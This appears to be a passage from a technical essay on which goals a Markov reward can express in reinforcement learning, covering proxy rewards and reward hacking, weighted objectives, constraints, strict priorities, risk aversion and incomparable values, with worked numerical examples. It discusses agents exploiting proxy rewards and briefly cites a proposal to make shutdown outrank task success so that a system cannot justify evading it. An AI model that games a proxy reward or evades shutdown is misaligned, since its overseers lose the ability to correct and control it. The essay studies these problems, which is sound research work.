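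### When two rewards can be optimised without conflict

Even an expressible task leaves Alice with the problem of choosing a reward that is close enough to the right one. Skalse and colleagues asked when Bob can safely optimise one reward in place of another. Two rewards form a hackable pair, like the cleaning robot's attic-only reward and its owner's, if there are policies π and π′ with

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

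Two rewards are unhackable if no change of policy raises the value of one and lowers the value of the other. A change that leaves either value the same doesn't count. This holds in two uninteresting cases. The rewards may be equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically, or one may be trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value.

Their main theorem is that no other way exists if the set of policies contains an open set, which is roughly some policy together with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. The set of all stochastic policies contains one.

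The two-state environment shows why. Its occupancies form a rectangle, with the deterministic policies at the corners and the stochastic policies everywhere else. Each reward has a direction in which value rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, then from any point inside the rectangle, some small move increases value under one reward and decreases it under the other.

Suppose the true reward gives 1 for action 2 in either state, and the proxy gives 1 on the left but 0.9 on the right. Bob starts by choosing action 2 half the time in both states. He then raises its probability to 0.69 on the left and lowers it to 0.28 on the right. His discounted count of action 2 goes up by 1 on the left and down by about 1.05 on the right, so the proxy's value rises by about 0.055 and the true value falls by about 0.05. The two rewards are therefore hackable, even though they differ only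 by 0.1 for action 2 on the right.

Because value is linear in occupancy, the two directions are the same at every point, so a conflict anywhere inside the rectangle means a conflict near every point inside it. Considering only good policies therefore doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds if Bob is certain to end up within some fixed distance of the optimum, however small, or if his policy is almost deterministic.

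When the set of policies is finite, a proxy can differ more from the true reward without reversing any comparison. The two rewards above both rank the four deterministic policies with 22 first, then 21, 12 and 11. If Alice keeps lowering the payment for action 2 on the right, that order survives until the payment reaches 0, when 22 ties with 21 and 12 ties with 11. The proxy then makes fewer distinctions than the true reward, but it doesn't reverse a comparison unless the payment becomes negative.

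Skalse and colleagues use the same idea to argue that every finite set of policies with at least two different occupancies has an unhackable pair of rewards that is neither equivalent nor trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the occupancies must not all lie on one line. The condition is needed because, with only two policies, any nontrivial reward must rank one above the other, so it either matches the true reward's ranking or reverses it.

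These results suggest that avoiding every conflict with Alice's task is a very high standard, whether or not a reward can express the task. If her task is an ordering of all stochastic policies that some reward expresses, her only safe nontrivial choices are that reward and its equivalents, and a small mistake produces a hackable proxy. If the task is inexpressible, she doesn't have even those choices.

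Skalse and colleagues call their definition of unhackability arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. One reason is that the definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies that do well by the true reward and badly by the proxy. Bob is unlikely to stumble on complicated policies of this kind, such as their example of solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple ones are more worrying, since Bob may find them early in training and then move away from them by optimising the proxy, as he does on the ring. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising the proxy led to hacking in five.

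Laidlaw and colleagues reject the definition as too restrictive and replace it with one based on a reference policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving. To count as a proxy, a reward must correlate with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy under the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition.

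The threshold gives sensible results in the ring example. If the reference policy circles counterclockwise, maximising the clockwise reward replaces one acceptable policy with another, so Alice has no reason to object. Once the one-way gate is added, maximising the same reward replaces an acceptable policy with a bad one.

### When the intent is not itself a reward

Both definitions start from a true reward, which an inexpressible task doesn't have. Skalse and colleagues observe that their definition uses only the two orderings of policies, so Alice's ordering can replace the true reward. On the ring, the clockwise reward and Alice's ordering are then a hackable pair. Only half of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition carries over. Alice can still judge whether Bob's final policy is worse than the reference policy, but the correlation requires a true reward for each state and action.

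The main hackability theorem doesn't carry over automatically, because its proof needs both values to be linear in occupancy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how to avoid this requirement. The paper concerns an agent that plans with a wrong model of its environment, so the reward stays the same but the transition function changes, and value isn't linear in the transition probabilities. Its argument instead uses the slopes of the two values as the policy changes. If some small change to a policy raises one value and lowers the other, the two values rank the original and changed policies in opposite orders.

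The same reasoning applies to many inexpressible intents. Suppose Alice scores each policy with a number that varies smoothly with its occupancy. Wherever her score and the reward rise fastest in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. With a nontrivial reward, this happens somewhere unless her score depends only on the policy's value under that reward and never falls as that value rises.

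Many natural scores fail this condition. In the two-state environment, suppose Alice wants Bob's discounted count of action 2 to be as close to 5 as possible. A reward for action 2 ranks counts as she does up to 5 and in the opposite order above 5. A reward against action 2 reverses her ranking up to 5 and matches it above 5. A reward that treats the two states differently depends on something that doesn't matter to her. Every nontrivial reward therefore reverses some of her comparisons.

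With some other scores, a reward for action 2 never contradicts Alice's ordering. For example, she may be fully satisfied once the count reaches 5 and not mind any excess. The reward still ranks higher counts above 5 over lower ones, which she considers equally good, so it doesn't express her ordering exactly, but the mismatch is harmless.

Avoiding collisions, with power use as a tiebreaker, is also free of reversals, although no smooth score represents it. Skalse and Abate use the hackability theorem to prove that no reward can express such priorities. A reward that did could never conflict with the reward for avoiding collisions, so by the theorem the two would be equivalent. The first reward would then tie equally safe policies, but Alice ranks those policies by how much power they use.

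### Is the whole ordering worth worrying about?

Alice could reply that she only cares about the policy Bob ends up with. Skalse and Abate would answer that training usually stops short of the optimum. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) gives the same reason for caring about whole orderings, and the robot that shuttles on the ring for a value of 7.48 supports this. But this is a reason to get the order right among policies that Bob might plausibly learn, and it gives Alice little reason to worry about reversals between two policies that no training run would reach.

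Abel and Ho instead object that expressiveness was never the main attraction of reward. They argue that much of the history of reward has to do with computational convenience, such as its fit with dynamic programming. On this view, calling a reward a proxy is a weak criticism, because a designer may knowingly accept an imperfect match to the task to get a problem that a computer can solve.

Greater expressiveness doesn't always require giving up dynamic programming. Abel and Ho's table of goal languages lists average reward, constrained objectives and risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than Markov reward and still compatible with dynamic programming. It lists strict priorities as more expressive too, but incompatible. Compatible languages can still differ in computational difficulty, and Abel and Ho note that average reward is harder to compute than discounted reward.

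Switching to another way of specifying objectives doesn't make every task expressible either. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 of them and argue that none is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Reward machines, which attach a small automaton to the reward, can express a task that average reward can't, and vice versa. So Abel and Ho have a good case for often keeping the Markov reward. But Alice can't tell from a reward's convenience how far Bob's behaviour will stray from what she wanted, so she also needs a measure of the loss.

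### How much can Alice lose?

The usual measure is regret, the gap between the best available score and the score of the policy Bob learns. Here the scores have to come from Alice's own scale. Skalse and Abate asked whether one could bound the worst-case regret when a single reward replaces a task with several objectives. They left the question for later work, and it still appears to be open.

If the task is a set of acceptable deterministic policies and Bob optimises perfectly, Alice can reward him for copying one member of the set and lose nothing. If he optimises imperfectly, she needs to know how far below the maximum his policy might fall. On the ring with the clockwise reward, the best bad policy has a value of 7.48, so a deterministic policy within 2.5 of the maximum must circle, but one within 3 might not.

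The problem can be much worse for tasks with several objectives. Skalse and Abate describe a choice between two actions that earn different kinds of reward, where the aim is to make the smaller total as large as possible. Suppose a robot waters one of two plants at each step, with γ = 0.9, and Alice scores it by the smaller of the two plants' expected discounted totals. Choosing at random with equal probability gives each plant 5, for a score of 5. Watering only one plant gives totals of 10 and 0, for a score of 0.

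This environment has one state, so a Markov reward consists of two numbers, one for watering each plant. If they differ, Bob's only optimal policy is to water the plant with the higher reward and let the other die. If they are equal, every policy is optimal, including watering only one plant. No choice of reward guarantees Alice more than 0 out of a possible 5, even though Bob optimises perfectly. A bound that covers every multi-objective task therefore can't rule out losing everything, so a useful bound would have to apply to a narrower class of tasks.

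Existing guarantees don't cover Alice's two plants. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when Bob maximises a correlated proxy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy's occupancy. This guarantee assumes a true Markov reward that the proxy only approximates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a planning horizon within which an inaccurate world model can't cause a relaxed form of reversal, but it assumes that the agent already has the right reward.

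## Kinds of realistic goals that no single Markov reward captures

Many people want to keep two plants alive, and no Markov reward can guarantee that. The same limit applies to less common goals, such as having a robot circle a pillar in either direction. Similar problems arise when Alice wants to combine several objectives, avoid risk, keep options open or respect values that she can't compare. Sometimes a reward still leads Bob to the best behaviour and misranks only the other policies, but sometimes it can't even single out the best behaviour.

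### Combining several objectives

Abel and Ho give the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured. They point out that goals are easier to combine than behaviours. Suppose a rat knows the best route to a big cheese and a blue one, and the best route to the big cheese and a pink one. If it averages the two routes, it may go straight to the big cheese and miss both of the others. So Alice should combine the goals first and then let Bob optimise. The obvious way to combine them is to write a reward for each goal and take a weighted sum.

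Theorem 1 of Skalse and Abate shows that a single Markov reward allows no other method. Suppose Alice has k rewards, all with the same discount, and a rule that ranks every policy, including the stochastic ones, using only its k values. If some Markov reward reproduces her ranking in the same environment, then so does

R(s, a) = w₁ R₁(s, a) + … + w_k R_k(s, a)

for some fixed weights, which may be zero or negative.

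The proof uses the occupancy formula. Alice's rule ranks two policies equally if they have the same k values, so the single reward must give them equal value too. All these values are linear in occupancy, and a linear function that stays constant whenever k others do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, if a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, and both the group and its members maximise expected utility, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. The version for policies needs its own proof because Bob's policies can't produce every probability distribution over trajectories.

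The theorem concerns whole rankings. Whether the best policy survives depends on Alice's rule.

### Balance

Suppose Alice has one spare concert ticket and two friends who want it, and Bob decides who gets it. Giving it to the first friend has payoffs (1, 0), and giving it to the second has payoffs (0, 1). If Bob picks the first friend with probability p, their expected payoffs are p and 1 − p. Alice ranks policies by the smaller of these expected payoffs, so she most prefers an even draw, which gives each friend 0.5.

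A weighted sum, w₁p + w₂(1 − p), fails as it did for the two plants. Unequal weights make Bob always choose the same friend, and equal weights make every p optimal. No weighting makes the even draw the unique optimum, so the sum captures neither the ranking nor the best behaviour.

Skalse and Abate show that a single Markov reward cannot, in general, rank policies by their lowest-valued objective unless the same objective always has the lowest value, in which case that objective alone determines the ranking. Their condition omits another case that a single reward can express, in which all the objectives rank policies identically.

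They suggest that balance is hard to express because Bob's best choice may depend on how much of each reward he has already received. That is true if Alice wants balance within each run. With the two plants and γ = 0.9, watering them alternately gives the drier plant a total of 4.74 in every run, while choosing at random gives it about 4.1 on average. But Skalse and Abate's definition compares expected totals, so Bob needs randomness rather than memory. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, sets out the proof that, for any policy that uses history, some memoryless stochastic policy has the same occupancy from a given start.

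In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study a wider class of goals, those that are convex functions of how often an agent takes each action in each state. Examples include imitating a demonstrator and satisfying constraints. The paper shows that a fixed Markov reward can't capture such goals in general.

Bob can still learn many of these goals by other means. Skalse and Abate point out that if Alice's score is a smooth function of the values, an algorithm can adjust the policy in whichever direction raises the score. The minimum is not smooth where the two payoffs are equal, but Skalse and Abate give a smooth approximation that can come as close to it as Alice likes.

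### Thresholds and constraints

A person may want each objective only to reach a certain level. Skalse and Abate consider a rule that ranks policies by how many of these thresholds they meet. No Markov reward reproduces this ranking if some policies meet a threshold that others miss.

With a single threshold, Bob can easily recover the best behaviour by maximising that objective, but two thresholds can be harder. If Alice wants each friend to have at least a 40% chance of the ticket, Bob must choose p between 0.4 and 0.6, and no weighting of the two friends' chances rules out every value outside that range.

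In a constrained task, Bob must maximise one objective while meeting a threshold on another. Bowling and colleagues mention a taxi that must balance safety, timeliness and energy use, and its operator might well set a limit on risk and ask for speed. Szepesvári gives a small example of what can go wrong. Bob starts on the left with probability 0.8 and on the right otherwise, and only his first step counts. On the left he can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second reward. On the right he can only stay, which earns 1 on both. Alice wants Bob to earn the highest main reward he can while keeping the expected second reward at 0 or above.

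If Bob moves right with probability q when he starts on the left, the two expected rewards are

main = 0.2 + 0.8q

second = 0.2 − 0.8q

The constraint allows q up to 0.25, which gives a main reward of 0.4. Never moving gives only 0.2, and always moving breaks the constraint, so the best policy is to randomize between moving and staying. The best policy also depends on the starting odds. If Bob starts on the left with probability 0.6, he may move with probability up to 2/3. By contrast, an ordinary Markov reward always has a policy that is best from every starting state.

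Alice might try adding the second reward to the main one with a weight λ, as a penalty for breaking the constraint. Bob then always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every q has the same value, so the correct weight makes the right policy optimal but doesn't distinguish it from the others. Szepesvári describes this as the flaw in the argument that a constrained problem is an ordinary one with the right weights. The flaw doesn't matter if the best policy that satisfies the constraint is deterministic, because Alice can always design a reward that singles out one deterministic policy.

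Constraints can even express the task of circling the ring. If the finish-line reward is extended to steps out of cell 0 in either direction, again with γ = 0.9, circling is worth 1.76 both ways. Shuttling between cell 0 and a neighbour is worth 5.26, and shuttling anywhere else is worth 1, because the robot leaves cell 0 only once. So requiring a value between 1.5 and 2 accepts exactly two of the 256 deterministic policies, the two that Alice wants. Szepesvári uses the same trick to encode the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to its start. That problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient algorithm can solve every case of it, or decide for every set of constraints whether any deterministic policy satisfies them.

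### Strict priorities

The robot that avoids collisions above all else, and saves power only as a tiebreaker, has a lexicographic goal, named after the way a dictionary orders words. Skalse and Abate's result rules out a Markov reward for the full ranking, but in a finite problem a small enough weight on power still recovers the best policy. Suppose the robot has three deterministic policies:

| Policy | Collision value | Power value | Collision value + 0.05 × power value |
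|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and thrifty | 0 | −4 | −0.2 |
| Careful but wasteful | 0 | −6 | −0.3 |
| Reckless | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The weighted sum ranks all three as Alice does. In general, let δ be the smallest nonzero difference between the collision values of any two deterministic policies, and D the largest difference between the power values of any two. If the weight on power is positive and below δ/D, a difference in power can't outweigh a difference in collisions. Here that limit is 0.5/6, or about 0.083. With a weight of 0.2, the sums are −0.8, −1.2 and −0.5, so the reckless policy ranks first.

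The ranking still goes wrong for stochastic policies. Some policy has an occupancy that is 90% thrifty and 10% reckless. Its collision value is −0.05 and its power value is −3.6, so at the original weight its sum is −0.23. This beats the careful but wasteful policy, although Alice would never accept extra collisions to save power. With a smaller weight, a less reckless mixture still produces the same reversal.

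Alice also has to know δ and D, or safe bounds on them, which requires knowing a lot about the environment. If Bob has a continuous range of choices, there may be no smallest difference. Suppose he exceeds walking pace by an amount v, from 0 to 1, with a collision risk of v² and a delay of 1 − v. If Alice weights delay by a small positive w, he minimises v² + w(1 − v) and picks v = w/2, which always carries some risk. If she sets w to 0, he keeps to walking pace but has no reason to take the quicker of two equally safe routes.

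Some methods relax the priority slightly. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps every policy within a chosen tolerance of the best on the first objective, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on. It also gives algorithms that learn such a policy. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) converts a priority ordering with tolerances into an equivalent scalar reward by transforming the subtasks and their Q-functions, the action values that Q-learning estimates. Such a reward depends on how the environment works as well as on what Alice wants, so she couldn't write it down at the start.

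Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, examine which preferences require priorities. They consider an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a plan worse than every safe plan. No ordinary utility function can represent this preference, because it would make a small enough chance of any finite loss worth taking. They prove that, under otherwise standard assumptions about rational preference, such a goal needs a reward with two parts. The agent first compares plans by their probability of staying safe and, if those are equal, by their expected reward given safety.

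In the illustration, Bob has four steps to plan, and some states carry a 0.1 chance of disaster. From one state he gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer, but from another he goes for the reward because both directions are equally safe.

They also prove that a finite lexicographic problem, like an ordinary one, always has a deterministic, memoryless policy that is best from every state, provided that each part of the reward has a discount below 1. Strict priorities therefore complicate Bob's best behaviour much less than constraints, which can leave a problem without such a policy, as Szepesvári's example shows.

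Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply the idea to shutting down an AI system. They want a shutdown instruction to take priority over the system's task, so that no amount of success at the task could justify evading shutdown. A large finite penalty for evasion would achieve this if Alice knew the maximum value of the task, so the case for a true priority is strongest when she doesn't know it.

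But under strict priority, if every route carries a slightly different risk, Bob will take any detour that reduces the risk by even one in a billion, and the second objective will almost never matter. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the approach suits only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be less common in practice, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

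### Objectives with different discounts

Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes that every objective has the same discount. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that even a plain sum can fail without that assumption. In his example, an agent chooses between work and play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, so its appeal lies mostly in the present. Work is worth 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Adding up the two discounted totals gives:

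| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play forever | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. If it recalculates every day, it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

To follow the best plan, Bob must remember that he has already played. This environment has only one state, so a Markov reward can't depend on whether he has played, and without memory the best he can do is work forever. The failure here affects the best behaviour, but Bob loses only 0.20 out of 3.20.

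Pitis proves a general impossibility result about combining objectives into one preference. The combined preference should satisfy three conditions. It should be indifferent between two plans whenever every objective is, a plan that is best today should still be best tomorrow, and each objective should make some difference. No Markov combination meets these conditions if the objectives may have any discounts and the environment offers at least three policies of which none is a mixture of the other two. The proof uses plans that differ on only one objective. The combined preference must discount at that objective's rate, but the same argument applied to another objective requires it to discount at that one's rate, which is impossible when the rates differ.

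If all the discounts are equal, a weighted sum works. Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct discount that everyone should share. A household robot serving two people has no obvious reason to assume they are equally patient.

### Attitudes to risk

Skalse and Abate describe a choice between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, but Alice might reasonably prefer the certain 5. For a single gamble, she can express this preference by rewarding Bob with the square root of each payoff, which makes the safe option worth 2.24 and the gamble worth 1.66 on average.

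This works because the square root is concave, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The difficulty arises when payoffs accumulate over many steps, because Alice's caution is about the total, while a Markov reward must be assigned at each step without reference to the total so far.

Theorem 2 of Skalse and Abate makes this precise. Suppose two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way by return, and the discount is at least 0.5. Then one return is just a rescaled and shifted version of the other:

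G₁ = b G₂ + a, with b > 0

So Alice can't replace her reward with one whose return is the square root of the original return. The same is true for the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic formulas that economists often use to describe risk aversion.

Let x and y be the state-action pairs with the highest and lowest rewards. When γ is at least 0.5, for any proportion, some sequence of x's and y's divides the total discounted weight between them in that proportion. So for any third pair z, repeating z forever has the same return as some sequence of x's and y's. The new reward must preserve that tie, so its numbers for x and y determine its number for z.

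Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs a limit on the discount, but it does need some limit. With γ = 0.1 and three pairs with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, the first step at which two trajectories differ outweighs all later steps. Changing the middle reward to 0.6 therefore doesn't change the ranking of trajectories, even though the new reward isn't a rescaled and shifted version of the old one. This rarely matters in practice because designers usually choose a discount of at least 0.9.

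A more important exception arises because the theorem covers all conceivable trajectories, including those the environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, Bob can reach each state by only one route, so the state determines everything he has earned so far. Alice can then choose rewards whose return is any transformation of the original one. The single gamble is the simplest case. Skalse and Abate reply that she would need to know the environment in detail and that the new reward would no longer fit if she moved Bob to a different environment.

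Mild caution may change only the ranking of policies, but stronger caution can make the best policy depend on the past. For example, Bob first receives 0 or 4 at random, then chooses between a certain 1 and an even chance of 3 or nothing. Alice scores him by the average square root of his total, without discounting. If he received 0, playing safe scores 1 and gambling scores 0.87. If he received 4, playing safe scores 2.24 and gambling scores 2.32. So he should gamble only if he received 4. If his state doesn't record the first payment, a memoryless policy can't do this, and the best one always plays safe, averaging 1.62 instead of 1.66. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that some memoryless policy always maximises ordinary expected return, so no Markov reward on these states can make gambling only after a 4 the sole optimum.

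Bowling and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which Alice subtracts a penalty for variance. Bob receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses another 0 or 1. If he always chooses 1, his total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If he chooses the opposite of what he received, his total is always 1. With a penalty of λ times the variance, the scores are:

always choose 1: 1.5 − 0.25λ

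choose the opposite: 1

Choosing the opposite is best when λ exceeds 2. Below that, always choosing 1 is best, and an ordinary reward for choosing 1 leads Bob to do that.

The variance example is cleaner than the square-root one but less convincing as a goal. When the first reward is 1, Bob turns down a free extra point to keep his total steady, which few people would want to do. Gambling only when one can afford to lose, as in the square-root example, is quite sensible.

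*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tests goals that combine risk with several objectives. An agent in a grid must bring two resources back to its starting point without meeting an enemy. A nonlinear formula gives priority to the first resource, and a separate setting controls how cautious the agent is. The less cautious agent loses to an enemy in some runs. The most cautious agent never does, but in 82% of runs it brings back only the second resource or nothing. The method optimises these goals directly, so an agent can learn them without a Markov reward.

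### Goals about what remains possible

Alice might tell Bob that he should always be able to return to the start, even if he never does. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, after the philosophers' word for facts about what is possible or necessary. Unlike a Markov reward, a modal goal depends on what Bob could have done instead as well as on what he does.

They represent a modal goal with a reward that depends on the environment's transition function as well as on the state and action. For example, Bob might lose a point whenever he enters a room that he can't leave. They prove in Theorem 3 that, in any one known environment, some ordinary Markov reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition function makes no real difference.

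The first part is easy because Alice can work out which rooms have no way back and write the penalties into an ordinary reward. The reason for the second part is easiest to see with two houses. In both, Bob can work in the cellar or the attic, and the attic has stairs. The cellar is more useful, but Alice doesn't want him there if he can't get out. In one house the cellar has stairs, and in the other he can only drop in through a hatch.

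Bob can go to either the cellar or the attic and stay there. Each policy produces the same states and actions in both houses, because he never tries to leave. An ordinary reward therefore gives each policy the same value in both houses. But Alice prefers the cellar in the first house and the attic in the second, so no single reward can match her preferences in both. A separate reward for each house can capture both her ranking of the policies and the best behaviour, but a single reward for the two houses can fail to capture either.

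If "expressible" means that some reward works in the given environment, modal goals are always expressible. Balance and constraints are different, because knowing the environment doesn't help express them. Skalse and Abate argue that expressing a goal separately in each environment isn't good enough, since Alice would have to list every state with no way back, while reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments she doesn't know. This is a good practical argument, but it doesn't show that a designer who knows the environment must settle for a misspecified reward.

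One reason to want such goals is that the real world may be slightly more dangerous than the simulation an agent was trained in. It's then safer to keep the agent away from places where it could quickly get into trouble than to penalise only the trouble itself. Research on avoiding side effects has similar aims.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way to learn such tasks. While doing its main task, the agent also estimates how well it could do at a side task, such as getting back to the start. Its main reward shrinks towards zero as that estimate falls. For the instruction to stay away from danger, the side task is to reach an unsafe state, and the agent instead subtracts its estimate from its reward. With a discount of about 0.7, a danger two steps away counts for 0.7, and one ten steps away for only 0.04. The agent may explore too little of the environment to estimate what it could do there. Skalse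 and Abate left building and testing the method to later work.

### Values that resist comparison

A reward gives every policy a number, so it ranks or ties any two policies. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that some values may not be comparable in this way. There may be no common scale for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and a breakfast. The paper draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball in general, only in some respect such as mass or length.

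Being unable to compare two things differs from finding them equally good. If Alice found the walk and the breakfast equally good, she would prefer a slightly nicer walk to the breakfast. If she can't compare them, she may still have no preference when the walk is slightly nicer. Giving both the same reward can't represent this, because any small bonus to one would rank it above the other.

Whether this makes a reward misspecified depends on what Alice needs the reward to do. Suppose she scores plans on happiness and justice, and prefers one plan to another only when it is at least as good on both and better on one. Any weighted sum with positive weights agrees with all her preferences, and she never prefers another plan to the one it selects. So if the reward only has to match the comparisons she makes, neither its ranking nor the behaviour it favours is wrong.

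However, the weights also settle the comparisons that Alice left open. Equal weights may lead Bob to one plan, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh similarly point out that other ways of specifying goals usually describe a preference incompletely, and that there is more than one way to fill in the rest. Filling in Alice's open comparisons is harmless if she is happy for Bob to choose any plan that she doesn't consider worse than another. But if she wants him to ask her when her values conflict, a fixed weighted sum gives him no reason to.

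Forcing a person to choose between incomparable options doesn't make them comparable. Benavoli and colleagues show that the person may choose at random and later reverse the choice. A system that assumes complete preferences would then treat the person as irrational, when the inconsistency comes from forcing the choice.

### Are such goals irrational?

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that many of these goals aren't coherent enough to count against it. Bowling and colleagues respond this way to evidence that people often choose irrationally. They distinguish a goal from what people do in pursuit of it, and their theorem assumes that goals can be stated rationally.

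The concert ticket example shows why this reply is appealing. The draw always ends with one friend holding the ticket, so if Alice thinks it equally good for either friend to have it, it is hard to see how a coin toss could be better than both outcomes. A similar objection can be raised against constrained goals. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which a constrained goal ranks one option above another, but reverses the ranking when each is replaced by an even chance of that option or a third one. That looks odd, since the third option is the same in both cases.

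Alice can answer that the draw is fairer because it gives both friends a chance. Even if fairness is part of the outcome, a Markov reward can't capture it here, because the reward depends only on the state and the action, and those are the same when the ticket is handed over whether or not Bob drew lots first.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls the requirement that all options be comparable perhaps the most questionable assumption of standard utility theory, but shows that dropping it creates another conflict. Suppose one plan scores 4 on happiness and 4 on justice, while a coin toss gives either 10 and 0 or 0 and 10. The toss averages 5 on each, so judged by averages it is better on both counts. Yet neither of its possible results is better than the certain plan by Alice's standards. It seems strange to prefer a gamble when none of its results is preferable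 to the alternative. The paper proves that, when preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of options, a principle ruling out such preferences conflicts with the rule that mixing the same third option into two gambles shouldn't change their ranking. It suggests giving up the mixing rule.

Not all of these goals are irrational. Maximising the average square root of total earnings meets all the standard requirements of expected utility, yet no Markov reward captures this goal when the state omits past earnings. Pitis finds that when individually rational objectives are combined under reasonable rules, the combined reward must depend on history. Strict priorities violate only the assumption that a small enough chance of disaster is worth taking for some gain, and many people would reject that assumption for good reasons.

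Even where the charge is fair, the misspecification remains. A regulator may limit a taxi company's average accident rate and let it maximise speed within that limit. The company then has a constrained goal, even if decision theorists object to it. If its engineers replace the limit with a fixed penalty per accident, the taxis may break the limit or drive more slowly than it requires.

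## How common inexpressible goals are

The concert ticket, the two plants and the taxi company's accident limit are hand-picked examples. They show that a sensible goal can be inexpressible, but not that a designer should expect to encounter one. Any estimate of how often that happens depends almost entirely on the population of goals sampled.

### Random sets of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues tested random tasks in an environment that by default has four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and a randomly chosen transition function. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, with two policies per set by default, and used their linear program to check whether a reward exists for each set. They repeated this while varying the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions,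 and how much the acceptable policies differ from one another.

In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The expressible fraction fell as the sets grew, and fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies became more dissimilar. Range realisation, which lets the acceptable policies differ in value, often succeeded where exact realisation failed. Abel and colleagues take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks aren't just contrived examples, though they warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

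One can work out much of this pattern by hand. The calculation below isn't in their paper, but it follows from results already described, provided that every policy visits every state. Four states and three actions give 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies and therefore 3,240 pairs. A pair is expressible only if its two policies differ in exactly one state, which is true of 324 pairs, or 10%. The same reasoning covers a few other sizes:

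| Acceptable policies, out of 81 | Exactly realisable | Range realisable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.4% |
| 80 | 0% | 100% |

Three policies pass the exact test only if they differ in a single state and use all three of its actions. They pass the range test if one of them differs from each of the others in a single state. With 80 acceptable policies, the range test is always passed, because some reward always ranks the one bad policy below the rest. The exact test always fails, because Alice can't also make the other 80 exactly equal. The optimal actions in each state never combine into exactly 80 policies.

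The size of the sets therefore matters a lot. The paper's appendix gives a default size of two, but also describes drawing the size at random from one up to the total number of policies. The exact and range fractions should be equal for sets of two, so they should differ only for larger sets.

The effect of dissimilarity is also easy to reproduce. Abel and colleagues start from one policy and toss a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to replace its action with a random one. Suppose a set contains the original policy and one variant made this way. If the coin never lands heads, the two are identical and the set is always expressible. With a fair coin the chance is 59%, and if the coin always lands heads it is 11%. (This assumes that the random action is sometimes the one already there.)

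The expressible share of pairs shrinks as environments grow. With three actions, it is 50% for two states, 10% for four and 1.6% for six. With 20 states and four actions, it is about one in 18 billion.

### Counting the orderings

Markov rewards can express an even smaller share of complete policy orderings, as another calculation that isn't in the paper shows. In the two-state task, Alice could put the four policies in 4! = 24 strict orders, but a Markov reward can produce only eight of them. The order depends only on which of the two actions the reward favours on the left, which it favours on the right, and which of these two differences is larger.

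The same idea gives a limit for four states and three actions. A reward consists of 12 numbers, so it is a point in a 12-dimensional space. For any two policies with different occupancies, the rewards that give them equal value form a hyperplane through the origin, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line through the centre of a page. The order of the policies changes only when the reward crosses one of these hyperplanes. There are at most 3,240 of them, one for each pair, and a standard bound limits the number of regions they can create:

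2 × [C(3239, 0) + C(3239, 1) + … + C(3239, 11)] ≈ 2 × 10³¹

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are 81!, or about 5.8 × 10¹²⁰, strict orderings of 81 policies, so a Markov reward can express fewer than one in 10⁸⁹ of them. The true share is even smaller because occupancies have to satisfy four equations, one for each state, which leaves only eight of the 12 dimensions to affect the order. That lowers the limit to about 1.5 × 10²¹ orderings.

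### Why random tasks are a poor guide

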